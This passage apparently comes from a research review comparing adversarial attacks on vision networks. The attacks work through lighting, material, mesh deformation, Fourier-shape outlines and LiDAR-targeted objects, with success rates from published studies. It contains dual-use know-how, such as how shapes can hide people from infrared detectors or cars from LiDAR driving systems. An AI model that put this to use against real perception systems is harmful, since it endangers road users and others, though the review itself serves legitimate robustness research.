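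Xiao and colleagues consider it important that an adversarial change be almost unnoticeable, and they criticise Liu and colleagues for using visible lighting changes. Zeng and colleagues also aim for imperceptible changes, which let them compare pixel attacks and scene-parameter attacks on equal terms.

Liu and colleagues disagree, arguing that relit and reshaped objects look more realistic than pixel attacks whether the largest change to a pixel is 0.82, 0.53 or 0.12. Yang and colleagues point out that a viewer normally has no original to compare with, so an altered image only has to look unsuspicious. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* makes a similar argument for real lamps, because light is everywhere and often looks like a natural effect. Cao and colleagues also want their cone to avoid suspicion by passing for a worn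 or broken one.

The second view is more convincing for scene-parameter attacks. A mug looks different under a desk lamp than by a window, but a network that recognises it in only one of those places has a fault, however obvious the difference is. A strict limit on pixel changes would exclude such cases and almost every change of pose.

When a change is visible, the researcher has to show that the right answer is still right, which an invisible change would guarantee. If the attacker turns off the lights, for example, the network's error proves nothing, because a person couldn't name the object either. Zeng and colleagues faced a subtler case when they attacked a network that answers questions about simple scenes. Their attack often worked mainly by changing the colour of the object in question, which could have made the original answer false. They inspected the images and concluded that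 the answer was still correct.

Xiao and colleagues' study suits this purpose because it tests whether people still give the true label. A covert attacker must also avoid suspicion, and Cao and colleagues' questions are a better model for that. Neither study measures how often such a dent or light would occur in ordinary life, and an image can look entirely natural even if the scene it shows is very rare.

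## Are these attacks weaker than pixel attacks?

Attacks that change scene parameters such as shape, lighting, material or viewpoint are weaker than pixel attacks for the same amount of change in the image, often by a wide margin. Most of the direct evidence comes from 2017 experiments by Zeng and colleagues on two image classifiers and a network that answers questions about pictures. In every comparison, the pixel attack fooled the network more often than the scene-parameter attack. The networks are old, so the exact success rates are mainly of historical interest, but the main reason for the gap is geometric and applies to newer networks too.

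### Five attacks on three networks

Zeng and colleagues used objects from 55 categories of ShapeNet, a public collection of 3D models. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-34 on 500 rendered images per category (125 models, each from four viewpoints). AlexNet then classified 73.59% of new images correctly, and ResNet-34 classified 79.35% correctly. They attacked 233 images, picked mainly for ResNet-34's high confidence. Any wrong label counted as a success. Each attack had at most 120 steps, and no pixel could change by more than 18 of the 255 brightness levels.

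They also attacked a network that answers questions about CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple objects. A question might ask how many objects of a certain kind a scene contains. They picked 100 images at random from those where the network had answered every question correctly. The success rates are all multiples of 1/300, so there were presumably three questions per image.

The table gives the success rates, with the average perceptibility in brackets (0.0068 means one brightness level everywhere).

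| What the attack changed | AlexNet | ResNet-34 | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100.00% (0.0057) | 99.57% (0.0051) | 96.33% (0.0021) |
| Surface normals | 89.27% (0.0108) | 88.41% (0.0093) | 83.67% (0.0068) |
| Illumination | 29.61% (0.0258) | 14.16% (0.0293) | 48.67% (0.0095) |
| Material | 18.88% (0.0258) | 3.43% (0.0552) | 8.33% (0.0123) |
| Normals, light and material together | 94.42% (0.0181) | 94.85% (0.0164) | 90.67% (0.0088) |

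Changing surface normals came closest to matching pixel attacks, but it altered the image nearly twice as much on the two classifiers. Changing normals, light and material together fooled the classifiers slightly more often than changing normals alone, but altered the image about 70% more. The material attack on ResNet-34 succeeded on only 8 images, so its high perceptibility may be based on just those eight.

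Illumination changes fooled AlexNet about twice as often as ResNet-34. But Zeng and colleagues had selected the images on which ResNet-34 was most confident, so the difference doesn't show that ResNet-34 is more robust to unusual lighting. The selection may also help explain why illumination changes worked best on question answering, where the images were chosen at random. On that task too, the pixel attack needed less than half as much change.

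The attacked question-answering network sometimes gave an answer of the wrong kind, such as "no" when asked for an object's shape. Changing the material was no more effective on questions about material than on other questions. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the limit on visible change, which kept the material close to the original.

The 18-level cap alone can't explain why most lighting and material attacks failed. On ResNet-34, the average lighting attack pushed only 1.6 of the image's roughly 200,000 pixels past the cap over its whole run, and the average material attack pushed none past it. Many attacks must have run out of steps while they still had room to change the image. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a more powerful search might find more errors, so their rates are best read as minimums.

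Liu and colleagues object that the renderer Zeng and colleagues used is a network trained to imitate physics, and is therefore biased towards its training images. This looks like a misunderstanding. The renderer comes from *Material Editing Using a Physically Based Rendering Network* (Liu, Ceylan and colleagues, 2017), which uses trained networks to estimate an object's shape, light and material from a picture, but renders with a fixed formula that adds up the light reflected from each direction. The complaint about speed is fairer. Liu and colleagues report that Zeng and colleagues needed 12 minutes on average to find an adversarial example, while their own method needs a few seconds.

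### Moving, turning and recolouring objects in Blender

The gap was much wider when Zeng and colleagues switched to Blender, where they could change only fourteen scene parameters. They attacked 102 images, two from each of 51 categories. On AlexNet, the pixel attack succeeded on 99 images and the scene-parameter attack on 14. On ResNet-34, the counts were 102 and 6.

ResNet-34's lower count for scene changes may be due to the shorter attacks, which had 200 steps, compared with 500 for AlexNet. The steps were also small because Adam, the optimization algorithm, seldom moves a parameter by much more than its learning rate per step, and that rate was 0.002. In 200 steps, a rotation could change by about 0.4, or 23 degrees if the unit was the radian. The penalty on visible change also discouraged rotation, because even a modest turn changes many pixels along an object's outline. We therefore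 can't infer much from these counts about what happens when an attacker can rotate an object freely.

For question answering, Zeng and colleagues could adjust three lamps as well as the objects. Within 500 steps, the scene-parameter attack succeeded on 22 of 100 targets and the pixel attack on 66. The pixel attack reached 93 when they allowed 1,200 steps. They didn't run the scene-parameter attack for that long because it required too much computation, and it might have improved too.

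### Can a change of scene reproduce a pixel attack?

When Zeng and colleagues tried to reproduce existing pixel attacks by changing the scene, AlexNet nearly always predicted the true label again. They suggest that re-rendering an image this way could serve as a defence. The result also points to a gap between the two kinds of attack, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears.

With three step sizes and two search algorithms, the rendered image got hardly any closer to the attacked image than the original was, so the scene may barely have changed. AlexNet had classified the original correctly, so it's not surprising that it usually classified the rendered image correctly too.

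A better search might reproduce part of a pixel attack, because changing the mug's surface normals can lighten or darken single pixels on it but can't alter an empty background. It is an open question whether a partial copy would still fool the network.

### Why a few parameters can do so little

A rough calculation, not in Zeng and colleagues' paper, shows how much an attacker loses by having to change many pixels at once.

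Write g for the gradient of the attacker's loss, a list with one entry for each of the n values in the image. If the total change has to stay small, a pixel attacker does best by changing the image exactly along g (with the sign that lowers the loss). A scene-parameter attacker usually can't. For small movements, each parameter changes the image in one fixed pattern, which the renderer's derivatives give, and k parameters can produce only mixtures of k patterns. The attacker can use only the part of g that such a mixture can reproduce:

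share = length of the reproducible part of g / length of g

"Length" here means the square root of the sum of the squares. The share also equals the effect of the best scene change divided by the effect of the best pixel change of the same size.

In the earlier example with one lamp and two pixels, the attacker wanted to brighten the first pixel and darken the second, but a stronger lamp brightened both. The lamp's pattern (0.7, 0.6) is almost at right angles to the desired pattern (1, −1), so the share is only about 0.08. An attacker with only this lamp would need to change the image about 13 times as much as a pixel attacker for the same effect.

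Real images have far too many values to work this out by hand, but there is a simple estimate for patterns that have nothing to do with g. Suppose that someone had drawn the k patterns at random. Each of the n independent directions in the image would then hold, on average, 1/n of the squared length of g. The k patterns together would capture k/n of it, and because the share compares lengths rather than squares,

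share ≈ √(k/n)

Zeng and colleagues used images of 448 by 448 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so n is 602,112. With the 147 lighting coefficients that Liu and colleagues use, the share would be √(147/602,112), or 1/64, so the attacker would need to change the image 64 times as much for the same effect on the loss. For normals, which have two angles per pixel against three colour values, the share would be √(2/3), or about 0.82.

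Zeng and colleagues described light and material differently from Liu and colleagues. Liu, Ceylan and colleagues' renderer represents light as a panorama of 64 by 128 points and a material with 108 parameters. If Zeng and colleagues kept those sizes, the shares were about 1/9 for light and 1/75 for material. The share for light is too high for a matt object, which blurs the panorama so much that only about nine numbers matter. That reduces the share to about 1/260. The share for a glossy object would be somewhere between 1/260 and 1/9.

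The figure for normals is probably too high as well. When the light has no colour, tilting a matt surface scales all three colours together, so the attacker has one useful pattern per pixel instead of two. The share then drops to √(1/3), or 0.58, and the attacker needs about 1.7 times as much change as in a pixel attack. Zeng and colleagues' attacks on normals had 1.9 times the perceptibility of their pixel attacks on AlexNet and 1.8 times on ResNet-34. These ratios are close to 1.7 partly by luck, since neither attack searched for the smallest change that would work.

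### How well the square root holds up

The square-root rule has good support. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved a version of it. If an attacker may use only k random directions, the smallest change that alters the label is about √(n/k) times as large as the smallest unrestricted change. The proof requires the boundary between two labels to be nearly flat around the image. They also tested the rule on several networks, using 1,000 images for each. For two networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the rule was accurate to within about 4% on average, even when the attacker could use only a hundredth of the directions.

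Liu and colleagues' lighting has only 1/4,096 as many numbers as the image, well outside the range that Fawzi and colleagues tested. With fewer directions available, the attacker also has to move further to reach the boundary, so the boundary must stay flat over a longer distance for the rule to hold. The rule is therefore less certain when there are few directions, which is also when it predicts the largest gap.

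An attack's strength also depends on how the researcher limits the change. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) attacked ResNet-50 while controlling only k randomly selected values out of the n in each image. The attacker's strength followed √(k/n) under a limit on the total squared change, and k/n under a cap on each value, like Zeng and colleagues' 18 levels. For 147 values, √(k/n) would be 1/64 and k/n would be 1/4,096.

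That harsher figure doesn't apply to lighting. It applies to an attacker who can change only 147 values in an image and has to leave the other 600,000 alone, whereas changing the lighting can bring nearly every pixel of the mug close to its cap. For patterns that spread over the whole image, the square root is still roughly right under either limit.

### Where the estimate fails

The estimate correctly ranks normals ahead of light and light ahead of material, but it greatly underestimates how well light and material attacks work. A share of 1/75 for material would mean that attacks on AlexNet typically needed a perceptibility of about 0.43. The 18-level cap allows at most 0.12, so nearly every material attack should have failed, yet 44 of the 233 succeeded. The average perceptibility of those 44 was only 4.5 times that of the pixel attacks. They were presumably the easiest cases, but random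 patterns would be unlikely to produce so many successes.

Neither real gradients nor the patterns that lights and materials produce are random. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) showed that an attack's success depends on how well the attacker's directions line up with the network's gradients. Small changes along directions at right angles to the gradient don't bring the image closer to an error, however many such directions there are. A few well-chosen directions can work on many images, because the gradients for different images have a lot in common.

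It's hard to tell in advance which of these cases the light on a mug resembles. A network trained on photographs taken in many kinds of light might have become insensitive to brightness, so that lighting changes do worse than random ones. Or it might rely on smooth shading to recognise a rounded shape, which would help the attacker. Zeng and colleagues' results fit the second possibility better, at least for the images on which the attack succeeded. Measuring the share directly would settle the question for a given network, and a differentiable renderer supplies all the derivatives needed to do so.

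Rendering is also nonlinear. If rendering and the network were both linear, the effects of several changes would add up. Zeng and colleagues checked this on a few successful Blender attacks by applying every combination of the changes to light, rotation, position and colour. In one case the effects were nearly additive. In another, rotating the object did little by itself, but combining the rotation with the colour change led to a drop of 26%. A calculation based on tiny separate changes misses such combinations, as well as what happens when the mug turns far enough to hide its handle.

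The most important limitation is the pixel budget. Pixel attacks change an image so little that even a change 64 times as large can be unremarkable. For AlexNet, 64 times the average perceptibility is about 0.36, or about 54 brightness levels in each colour channel, and switching on a second lamp can easily change an image that much. A scene-parameter attack can therefore be weak at a fixed pixel budget but still succeed often when the scene only has to look normal.

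In an example from Fawzi and colleagues, the attacker could only make changes built from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in various sizes and positions. This left 1 of every 228 directions in which the image could be changed. Under the square-root rule, such an attack should need a change about 15 times as large as the best pixel attack, but the altered picture, which the network labelled "pineapple", still looked identical to the original.

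### Later comparisons

No later experiment seems to repeat Zeng and colleagues' comparison on newer networks, with a renderer and the same pixel limit for both attacks. Liu and colleagues show sample pictures of pixel and scene changes of equal size but don't report success rates for them. Xiao and colleagues reached nearly 100% success by moving vertices, but they limited surface roughness instead of the change to each pixel.

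The closest thing to a matched comparison is *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019), which altered photographs of faces with a neural network instead of a renderer. The network has adjustable settings for attributes such as age, glasses and nose shape. The target was a classifier that labelled faces as male or female with 99.7% accuracy. On 500 test images, changing the nose alone cut its accuracy to 14%, and changing age, chubbiness and skin tone together cut it to 1%.

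For comparison, they ran pixel attacks that could change each pixel value by as much as the largest change in their own attacks. One strong pixel attack reduced accuracy to 0%, a second left it at 26.2%, and a single-step method left it at 91.6%. By these figures, changing three facial attributes lowered accuracy more than two of the three pixel attacks did.

The limit was 1.74, however. Even if pixel values ran from −1 to 1, an attacker could change each one by 87% of the full range, enough to replace most of the picture. A pixel attack that fails with this much freedom has a poor search method. The comparison shows that changing a few meaningful settings can be enough to fool a classifier, but it provides little evidence about which kind of attack is stronger when changes have to be small.

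Joshi and colleagues also tested directly how the number of settings affects an attack. In an artificial test with images of only 100 pixels, attacks grew stronger as the number of adjustable directions rose, as the subspace argument predicts. The results on faces were mixed. Allowing a sixth attribute in one of their models cut the classifier's accuracy from 70.4% to 39.4%, but chaining the models for glasses, age and nose left accuracy at 18%, slightly higher than when the attack changed only the nose. Extra settings shouldn't weaken the best possible attack, because the attacker can leave them unchanged, so the search probably missed better combinations.

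More recent work with renderers could make a proper comparison but doesn't. *R-PGA* (2026) uses a renderer that stores albedo, surface normals, roughness and metallic shine separately, along with the surrounding light, but its attack alters the albedo. *UniTexture* (2026), which attacks models that control robots, adjusts lights and materials until the rendered objects match the robot's camera images. It then freezes the lights and materials and changes only the texture. Both papers already represent light and material as adjustable numbers, so attacking these under the same pixel limit as the texture should be feasible.

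## Can displaced vertices fool image classifiers and detectors?

An attacker who knows the network, the camera position and the lighting can displace an object's vertices so that an image classifier gives almost any chosen wrong answer. The same object fools the classifier much less often from a new viewpoint or in a different renderer. Most of the evidence for both findings comes from *MeshAdv*, in which Xiao and colleagues attacked two classifiers. There is less evidence about detectors, which locate objects as well as name them.

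### Seven kinds of object without texture

Xiao and colleagues wanted to cause errors that only shape could explain, so they used models with the same albedo on every face. A plain grey aeroplane, for example, is still easy to recognise. The models came from the public PASCAL3D+ collection and included aeroplanes, bicycles, boats, bottles, chairs, dining tables and sofas. They then resampled the meshes into more triangles of roughly equal size, which gave the attack more vertices to move.

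For each class, they picked random camera positions and lit the object with one lamp and uniform background light. They kept 72 of these settings per class, all with the unaltered object correctly classified by both DenseNet and Inception-v3, for a total of 504 images. They then tried to make each network assign every image to each of the other six classes, which makes 3,024 targeted attacks per network.

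The attack minimises

L = L_adv + λ L_smooth

L_adv falls as the network's probability for the target label rises. L_smooth is the Laplacian loss, which keeps the surface smooth. The weight λ was chosen by five rounds of binary search, which tries a value and then halves the remaining range according to the result. Each round ran 1,000 steps of the Adam algorithm.

They ran the same experiment on texture, changing the colour of each face without moving the vertices. The table gives the share of attacks that produced the target label.

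| What the attack changed | Network | Easiest target | All targets | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | DenseNet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shape | Inception-v3 | 100% | 99.8% | 98.6% |
| Texture | DenseNet | 100% | 99.8% | 98.6% |
| Texture | Inception-v3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Shape and texture attacks both have success rates so close to 100% that the table can't show which is stronger. The hardest targets had a Laplacian loss 3.6 times that of the easiest on DenseNet and 4.8 times on Inception-v3, so some wrong labels took noticeably more deformation than others. The texture attacks changed face colours by only about three steps out of 255 on average, but that can't be fairly compared with a displacement.

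Heatmaps of the altered meshes show that vertices moved most where the surface curves sharply and is close to the camera, for example along edges. Xiao and colleagues saw this pattern in a few pictures and didn't measure a correlation. They explain that moving a vertex in these places changes the normals a lot. That can't be the whole explanation, because on triangles of equal size the same movement tilts a face by the same angle whether the surrounding surface is flat or curved. Faces close to the camera also cover more pixels, which probably matters too. And where a surface bends sharply, its faces point in many directions, so some are bound to be at a slant to the lamp, where a tilt changes brightness most.

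### Why did nearly every attack succeed?

Zeng and colleagues had found that attacks through light and material usually failed. The biggest difference with vertex attacks is probably that thousands of vertices give an attacker local control, which a lamp doesn't. The same team's attack on surface normals gave similar control and had already succeeded on nearly 90% of images.

Xiao and colleagues also made a new mesh for each image. Each mesh only had to work from one camera position under one light, so the search could tune it to one arrangement of pixels. They set no limit on how much a pixel could change, whereas Zeng and colleagues capped the change at 18 brightness levels. The search could also lower the weight on smoothness until the attack worked.

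*MeshAdv* also allowed longer searches, with up to 5,000 steps per attack over five rounds, compared with 120 for Zeng and colleagues. Zeng and colleagues started from images that the network classified with high confidence, while *MeshAdv* required only a correct classification. Its near-perfect success rate is therefore good evidence that some change of shape will fool the network in almost any single picture of these objects, but much weaker evidence that changing vertices is more efficient than changing pixels.

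*MeshAdv* worked well with the kind of differentiable renderer that Alcorn and colleagues found surprisingly noisy when they used it to turn objects. This is probably because turning an object moves its outline, where the renderer only approximates the derivative. A small dent mostly changes shading, for which the renderer has an exact formula.

### Detectors

A detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a label and a confidence score. To hide an object from YOLOv3, a widely used detector, Xiao and colleagues searched for a shape that lowered the highest probability of that object's label in any box.

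They built a virtual room with a desk and a chair, and put the Stanford Bunny, a standard 3D test model, on the desk. By reshaping the bunny slightly, they made YOLOv3 miss the desk or, with a different shape, miss everything in the scene. They then inserted a reshaped object into a real outdoor photograph, lighting the object to match an estimate of the sky. YOLOv3 stopped detecting a real dog in one version and a real bicycle in another. The unaltered object in the same photograph did not have this effect.

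The detector results are demonstrations on a few scenes, and Xiao and colleagues give no success rate for them. They also differ slightly from the classifier results, because reshaping an object made YOLOv3 miss the things around it. They don't show whether YOLOv3 would miss a reshaped object itself, such as a dented chair.

### New viewpoints

A physical adversarial object has to work from more than one viewpoint. Xiao and colleagues tested whether a single mesh could do this by optimising it for 5, 10 or 15 camera directions at once, then trying it from 20 new directions within the same range. They varied only the azimuth, the camera's horizontal angle around the object. The table gives the targeted success rate on the new views.

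| Views used in the search | 45° to 60° | 35° to 70° | 15° to 75° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 45% | 28% |
| 10 | 73% | 58% | 38% |
| 15 | 79% | 74% | 48% |

The attack succeeds less often as the range of viewing angles widens and more often as the number of views increases. The average gap between the views used in the search largely explains both trends. With fifteen views across 15 degrees, the average gap is one degree and the attack succeeds 79% of the time. The rate is 67% at a gap of three degrees, 48% at four degrees, and 28% at twelve degrees. The other five results nearly fit the same order.

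This suggests that an attacker could cover a wider range by adding views. But the widest range tested is a sixth of a full circle. Covering the whole circle at one-degree intervals would take 360 views, and more if height or distance also varied. A single shape might not work for all of them.

Liu and colleagues got much worse results when they didn't restrict the views to a narrow range. They sampled 500 random views from which the network classified an object correctly, and optimised the shape for a few of them. Optimising for one view fooled the network on 0.6% of views, and optimising for five fooled it on 3.6%. They say in one place that these percentages are of unseen views, and in another that they are of all the views. If the 500 include the five used in the optimisation, and the attack worked on all five, the rate on new views is only about 2.6%.

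An attacker who knows where the cameras will be can still reshape an object to fool a classifier from several angles. Liu and colleagues reshaped a jaguar so that the classifier called it a cat from one side and a dog from another. Xiao and colleagues criticized this work for using target classes too similar to the original objects. That criticism is reasonable for the jaguar but less fair to the other examples, in which a network that was 99% confident an object was a banana became 91% confident it was a slug, and another reshaped object was classified as an assault rifle.

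### New renderers and new networks

The renderer in *MeshAdv* leaves out shadows and light reflected between surfaces. To test whether the attacks depended on these omissions, Xiao and colleagues rendered the altered meshes again with the same camera and lights in Mitsuba, a slower program that produces photorealistic images. DenseNet misclassified 59.8% of these images and Inception-v3 misclassified 60.9%, but they rarely gave the label that the attack had aimed for.

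The rate also depended on the original target. Meshes designed to look like a bicycle to Inception-v3 still caused an error 83.3% of the time, compared with 32.1% for those designed to look like a chair. Xiao and colleagues don't say alongside these figures how often the classifiers misclassified the unaltered meshes in Mitsuba, so some of the 60% may be ordinary errors caused by the new renderer.

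Xiao and colleagues objected that Liu and colleagues' custom renderer makes it hard to tell whether the renderer or the object caused an error, but their own result raises the same doubt. If a targeted attack works almost every time in one renderer and hardly ever in another, it must depend on shading details that a real camera may not reproduce.

To attack a scene with unknown camera and light settings, they adjusted a virtual camera until the object's silhouette matched the one in the Mitsuba image. They then adjusted five lamps and a background light until the shading matched as well as possible. During the attack, they made small random changes to these estimates so that the mesh wouldn't depend on exact values. In the two scenes they show, a classifier labeled an airliner a hammerhead shark, and a reshaped bunny hid a chair from a detector. The method needs the original mesh, its silhouette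 in the scene and full access to the network, which would be hard for an attacker to get outside a laboratory.

Liu and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between networks by computing them against ResNet and showing the resulting images to four other networks. The altered shapes fooled SqueezeNet 71.1% of the time, AlexNet 70.3%, VGG 58.9% and DenseNet 40.1%. These rates are far higher than those for new views, probably because the images stayed the same and networks trained on similar photographs learn similar features. But AlexNet and SqueezeNet are also the least accurate of the four on ordinary photographs, and there is no error rate for the unaltered objects to compare against, so the attack may not have caused all of those two networks' errors.

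### Is a small dent just another kind of paint?

Alcorn and colleagues criticized Liu and colleagues' work, arguing that tiny changes of geometry act like changes of texture. This objection may also apply to *MeshAdv*, whose displacements are hard to see. If they are right, these experiments are indirectly changing the object's texture.

Under the shading rule, a face on the grey mug with an albedo of 0.8, at 45 degrees to the lamp, becomes 2% darker when tilted 1.1 degrees away from the lamp. Lowering its albedo to 0.784 has the same effect. A change in albedo can match a tilt in this way for nearly every face the lamp reaches, except those so white that no paint could make them brighter.

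The equivalence also holds when the viewpoint changes, because a matt surface looks equally bright from every direction. The painted mug and the dented mug match from every side as long as the lamp doesn't move and the outline hardly changes. A texture chosen to imitate the same dents would have failed on the same new views, so Liu and colleagues' 3.6% on those views isn't evidence that shape is worse than texture.

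When the lamp moves, a small dent's effect fades or reverses, while dark paint stays dark. An attack that uses small dents therefore depends on the lighting more than a painted one does, which is a disadvantage if it has to work outdoors all day.

Alcorn and colleagues are right about any experiment with matt surfaces, fixed light and tiny displacements, including most of Liu and colleagues' work on geometry. Their objection applies less fully to *MeshAdv*, which uses a renderer that also gives approximate derivatives at the object's outline and sets no hard limit on how far vertices can move. Some of its attacks may have worked by changing the object's silhouette, which paint cannot do.

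Rendering the altered aeroplane under perfectly uniform light would show whether its outline alone causes it to be mistaken for a bicycle. In this kind of renderer, a matt face under such light has the same brightness whichever way it points, so the dents produce no shading and only the outline is left. Neither Xiao and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report this test.

### Outlines with a fixed colour

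Another way to separate shape from paint is to fix the colour and let the attacker change only the outline. Wang, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks*, did this with flat shapes instead of meshes. They describe a closed curve as

F(t) = Σ c_k e^(ikt), for k from −K to K

Each term describes a point that moves round a circle k times as t runs from 0 to 2π, and c_k sets the circle's size and the point's starting position. Adding the terms traces the outline. The terms for k = 1 and k = −1 make an ellipse, and higher values of k add finer bumps. With K = 10 there are 21 coefficients, or 42 real numbers, since each coefficient has two parts.

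To turn the curve into pixels, the program calculates how many times the curve winds around each pixel, which is 1 inside a simple outline and 0 outside. It approximates this count with a sum that varies smoothly as the curve moves, so it can calculate how each coefficient affects the image. This supplies the information about outlines that Liu and colleagues' derivatives lack.

The attack places a solid white shape over a person in a photograph and adjusts its outline until a detector no longer detects the person. In one example, YOLOv3's confidence in the detection was between 93.2% and 94.9% with rectangles, ellipses, triangles and stars of similar area, but fell to 15.9% with the optimised shape. On 140 photographs from the standard COCO dataset, more detailed outlines succeeded more often, and the method also worked against the detectors RetinaNet and FCOS.

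Wang and colleagues conclude that the geometry of the outline causes the failure, rather than the covering of the person. The comparison rules out colour, texture and the amount of covered area as explanations. But the failure could still depend on which parts of the person the shape covers, because an irregular outline can reach the head and shoulders while leaving less useful areas exposed. This is a serious alternative because, in another of their experiments, masking just the face of a boxer dog, 11.5% of the picture, made a classifier call it a basenji. Moving the optimised shape a little, or flipping it left to right, would help to show how much depends on the outline itself.

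Their classification experiment avoids this problem because it uses a single shape on a black background, where there is nothing to cover. They adjusted the shape's outline to make networks give each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. Once K was above 20, most of the seven networks gave the intended label for more than 96% of classes, and the weakest did so for about 90%. An outline alone can therefore determine a classifier's answer. Some of these answers are hardly errors, though, since the shape for "tench" looks like a fish.

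In a follow-up, *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a physical version for infrared cameras, which record heat instead of colour. They cut the shape from insulating foil, which looks cold and dark to the camera, and a person held it while walking toward the camera from 45 metres away to 15. The table gives the share of the time that YOLOv3's confidence in detecting the person was below each threshold.

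| Distance | Below 0.5 | Below 0.3 | Below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 to 45 m | 100% | 92% | 10% |
| 25 to 35 m | 88% | 60% | 11% |
| 15 to 25 m | 31% | 16% | 4% |

The attack gets much weaker as the person comes closer and the camera picks up more detail. Its success rate also depends heavily on the detector's threshold, which the operator can change. Yong and colleagues found the same in simulation with a rival attack, whose success rate fell from about 95% at a threshold of 0.8 to 10% at 0.6. Their physical test compares the person holding the foil with someone holding nothing. A comparison with a plain rectangle of the same foil would have better shown how much the outline contributes.

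### Mesh attacks since MeshAdv

Research on fooling cameras has since moved mostly towards texture. *SABER* (2025) describes how early work on textures and mesh vertices developed into camouflage for whole vehicles. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) says a common strategy is now to optimise a texture on a fixed mesh. It also says detectors generally withstand tiny changes better than classifiers.

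An experiment on driving software supports that choice, at least for cameras. In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) inserted virtual traffic cones into recorded street scenes and tried to hide them from BEVFormer, a detector that combines images from several cameras and earlier frames into an overhead map of the road. They adapted the mesh attack of Cao and colleagues to use one deformed cone with a fixed texture in every scene. This attack lowered BEVFormer's average score for the cone from 0.78 to 0.42. Of the cones that had originally scored at least 0.3, 41.9% fell below that level. Their own attack, which changed the cone's colours but kept its shape, lowered the average score from 0.79 to 0.10 and succeeded 85.5% of the time.

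In one respect the 41.9% is more impressive than *MeshAdv*'s near-perfect rate, because a single shape had to work in many scenes not used in the search. The comparison with colour is less reliable. Cui and colleagues built the colour attack themselves and represented the recoloured cone as a cloud of small flat discs rather than a mesh. The two attacks also had different limits. Even so, the deformed cones were visibly distorted and still did only half as well as the repainted ones.

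## Can an object's shape hide it from LiDAR and driving systems?

An object's shape has hidden it from LiDAR and driving systems in many recorded and simulated scenes and in a few small physical tests. Many self-driving cars carry a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Researchers have designed shapes that make driving software miss a traffic cone, or miss a whole car with the shape on its roof. The reported effects range from a few percent to 100%. Much of the spread comes from how researchers count a success and whether one shape has to work in a single scene or thousands.

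### What a laser measures

A LiDAR sends out a pulse of light and times its reflection. As Guesmi and Shafique (2024) explain in *Navigating Threats*, the speed of light is constant, so the delay gives the distance:

distance = speed of light × delay / 2

A laser pulse reflected from an object ten metres away returns after about 67 billionths of a second. The sensor sweeps its beams across the scene to build a point cloud, which is a list of 3D positions. One common model has 64 beams, spaced about 0.4 degrees apart. At seven metres, neighbouring beams are about 5 centimetres apart, so a one-metre traffic cone gets about 20 rows of points and a mug gets two.

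Paint doesn't move these points, because light takes the same time to return from a white surface as from a blue one. The sensor also records the strength of each reflection, which depends on the material, and some detectors use this. In *OBJVanish*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered the reflection strength of simulated pedestrians, and the share found by a detector called PointRCNN fell from 89.6% to 73.6%. Most work on shape leaves out reflection strength so that only the geometry can cause an error.

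### From a detection score to a vertex

To attack a LiDAR detector through a mesh, the attacker replaces the camera's renderer with a program that traces laser beams. The program finds the triangle that each beam hits first. If the sensor is at o, the beam points along d, and the triangle has a corner v and a normal n, the beam travels a distance

s = n · (v − o) / (n · d)

The derivative with respect to one corner v_i is

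∂s/∂v_i = w_i n / (n · d)

where w_i is the weight of that corner at the point of impact. It is 1 at the corner itself and 0 along the opposite edge, and the three corners' weights add up to 1. Suppose a beam hits the middle of a triangle squarely, so that each weight is a third. Pushing one corner 3 centimetres towards the sensor brings the measured point 1 centimetre closer. If the beam arrives at 60 degrees to the normal and the corner moves 3 centimetres along the normal, the measured point moves 2 centimetres along the beam.

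A dent changes a camera image mainly by tilting the object's faces, so the effect depends on the lighting. A LiDAR emits its own light and measures the surface's displacement directly. As with a camera, though, the derivative of the reading with respect to shape omits the jump at the object's edge, where a beam misses the object and hits whatever is behind it.

There is a second obstacle inside the detector. Many detectors divide space into cells and record, for example, whether each cell contains a point. Moving a point within its cell then changes nothing, and moving it across the border changes the record all at once, so there is no useful slope. Cao and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no answer with a smooth one. Along each axis, a point at distance a from the centre of a cell of width L gets the weight

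½ − ½ tanh(μ(a − L/2))

which is close to 1 inside the cell and close to 0 outside. The constant μ sets how sharply it falls at the border. Multiplying the weights for the three axes gives the point's membership of the cell, and adding up memberships gives a smooth count of the points in it.

The alternative is to search without gradients. In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) optimised meshes with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of 16 candidates, recombines the others and adds random changes. On a detector that allowed both methods, the genetic algorithm did about as well as a gradient-based search. Cao and colleagues found a large gap: their genetic search succeeded in 9% of scenes, while their gradient-based search succeeded in 100% with half as many trial objects. This may be because Tu and colleagues' mesh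 had only 162 vertices and plenty of room to move them, while Cao and colleagues let each vertex move at most 2 centimetres along each axis.

### An object on a car roof

Tu and colleagues wanted a single object that would hide any car carrying it. They started with a slightly flattened sphere, 1.4 metres across and 1 metre high, and searched for a shape that would fit within a box of that size. They inserted the object into KITTI, a public set of LiDAR recordings made from a car, with 6,864 cars in the training set and 6,544 in the validation set. All the tests added simulated points for the object to recorded point clouds.

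The attack succeeded if the detector had found the car before and no longer did. A car counted as found if the predicted box and the true box had an overlap of more than 0.7, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. This strict threshold makes it easier for the attack to succeed. Sliding an otherwise perfect box 71 centimetres along a four-metre car is enough to fail it, so some "hidden" cars may only have been slightly misplaced. Tu and colleagues also tried other thresholds, and the attack lowered the share of cars found at those too.

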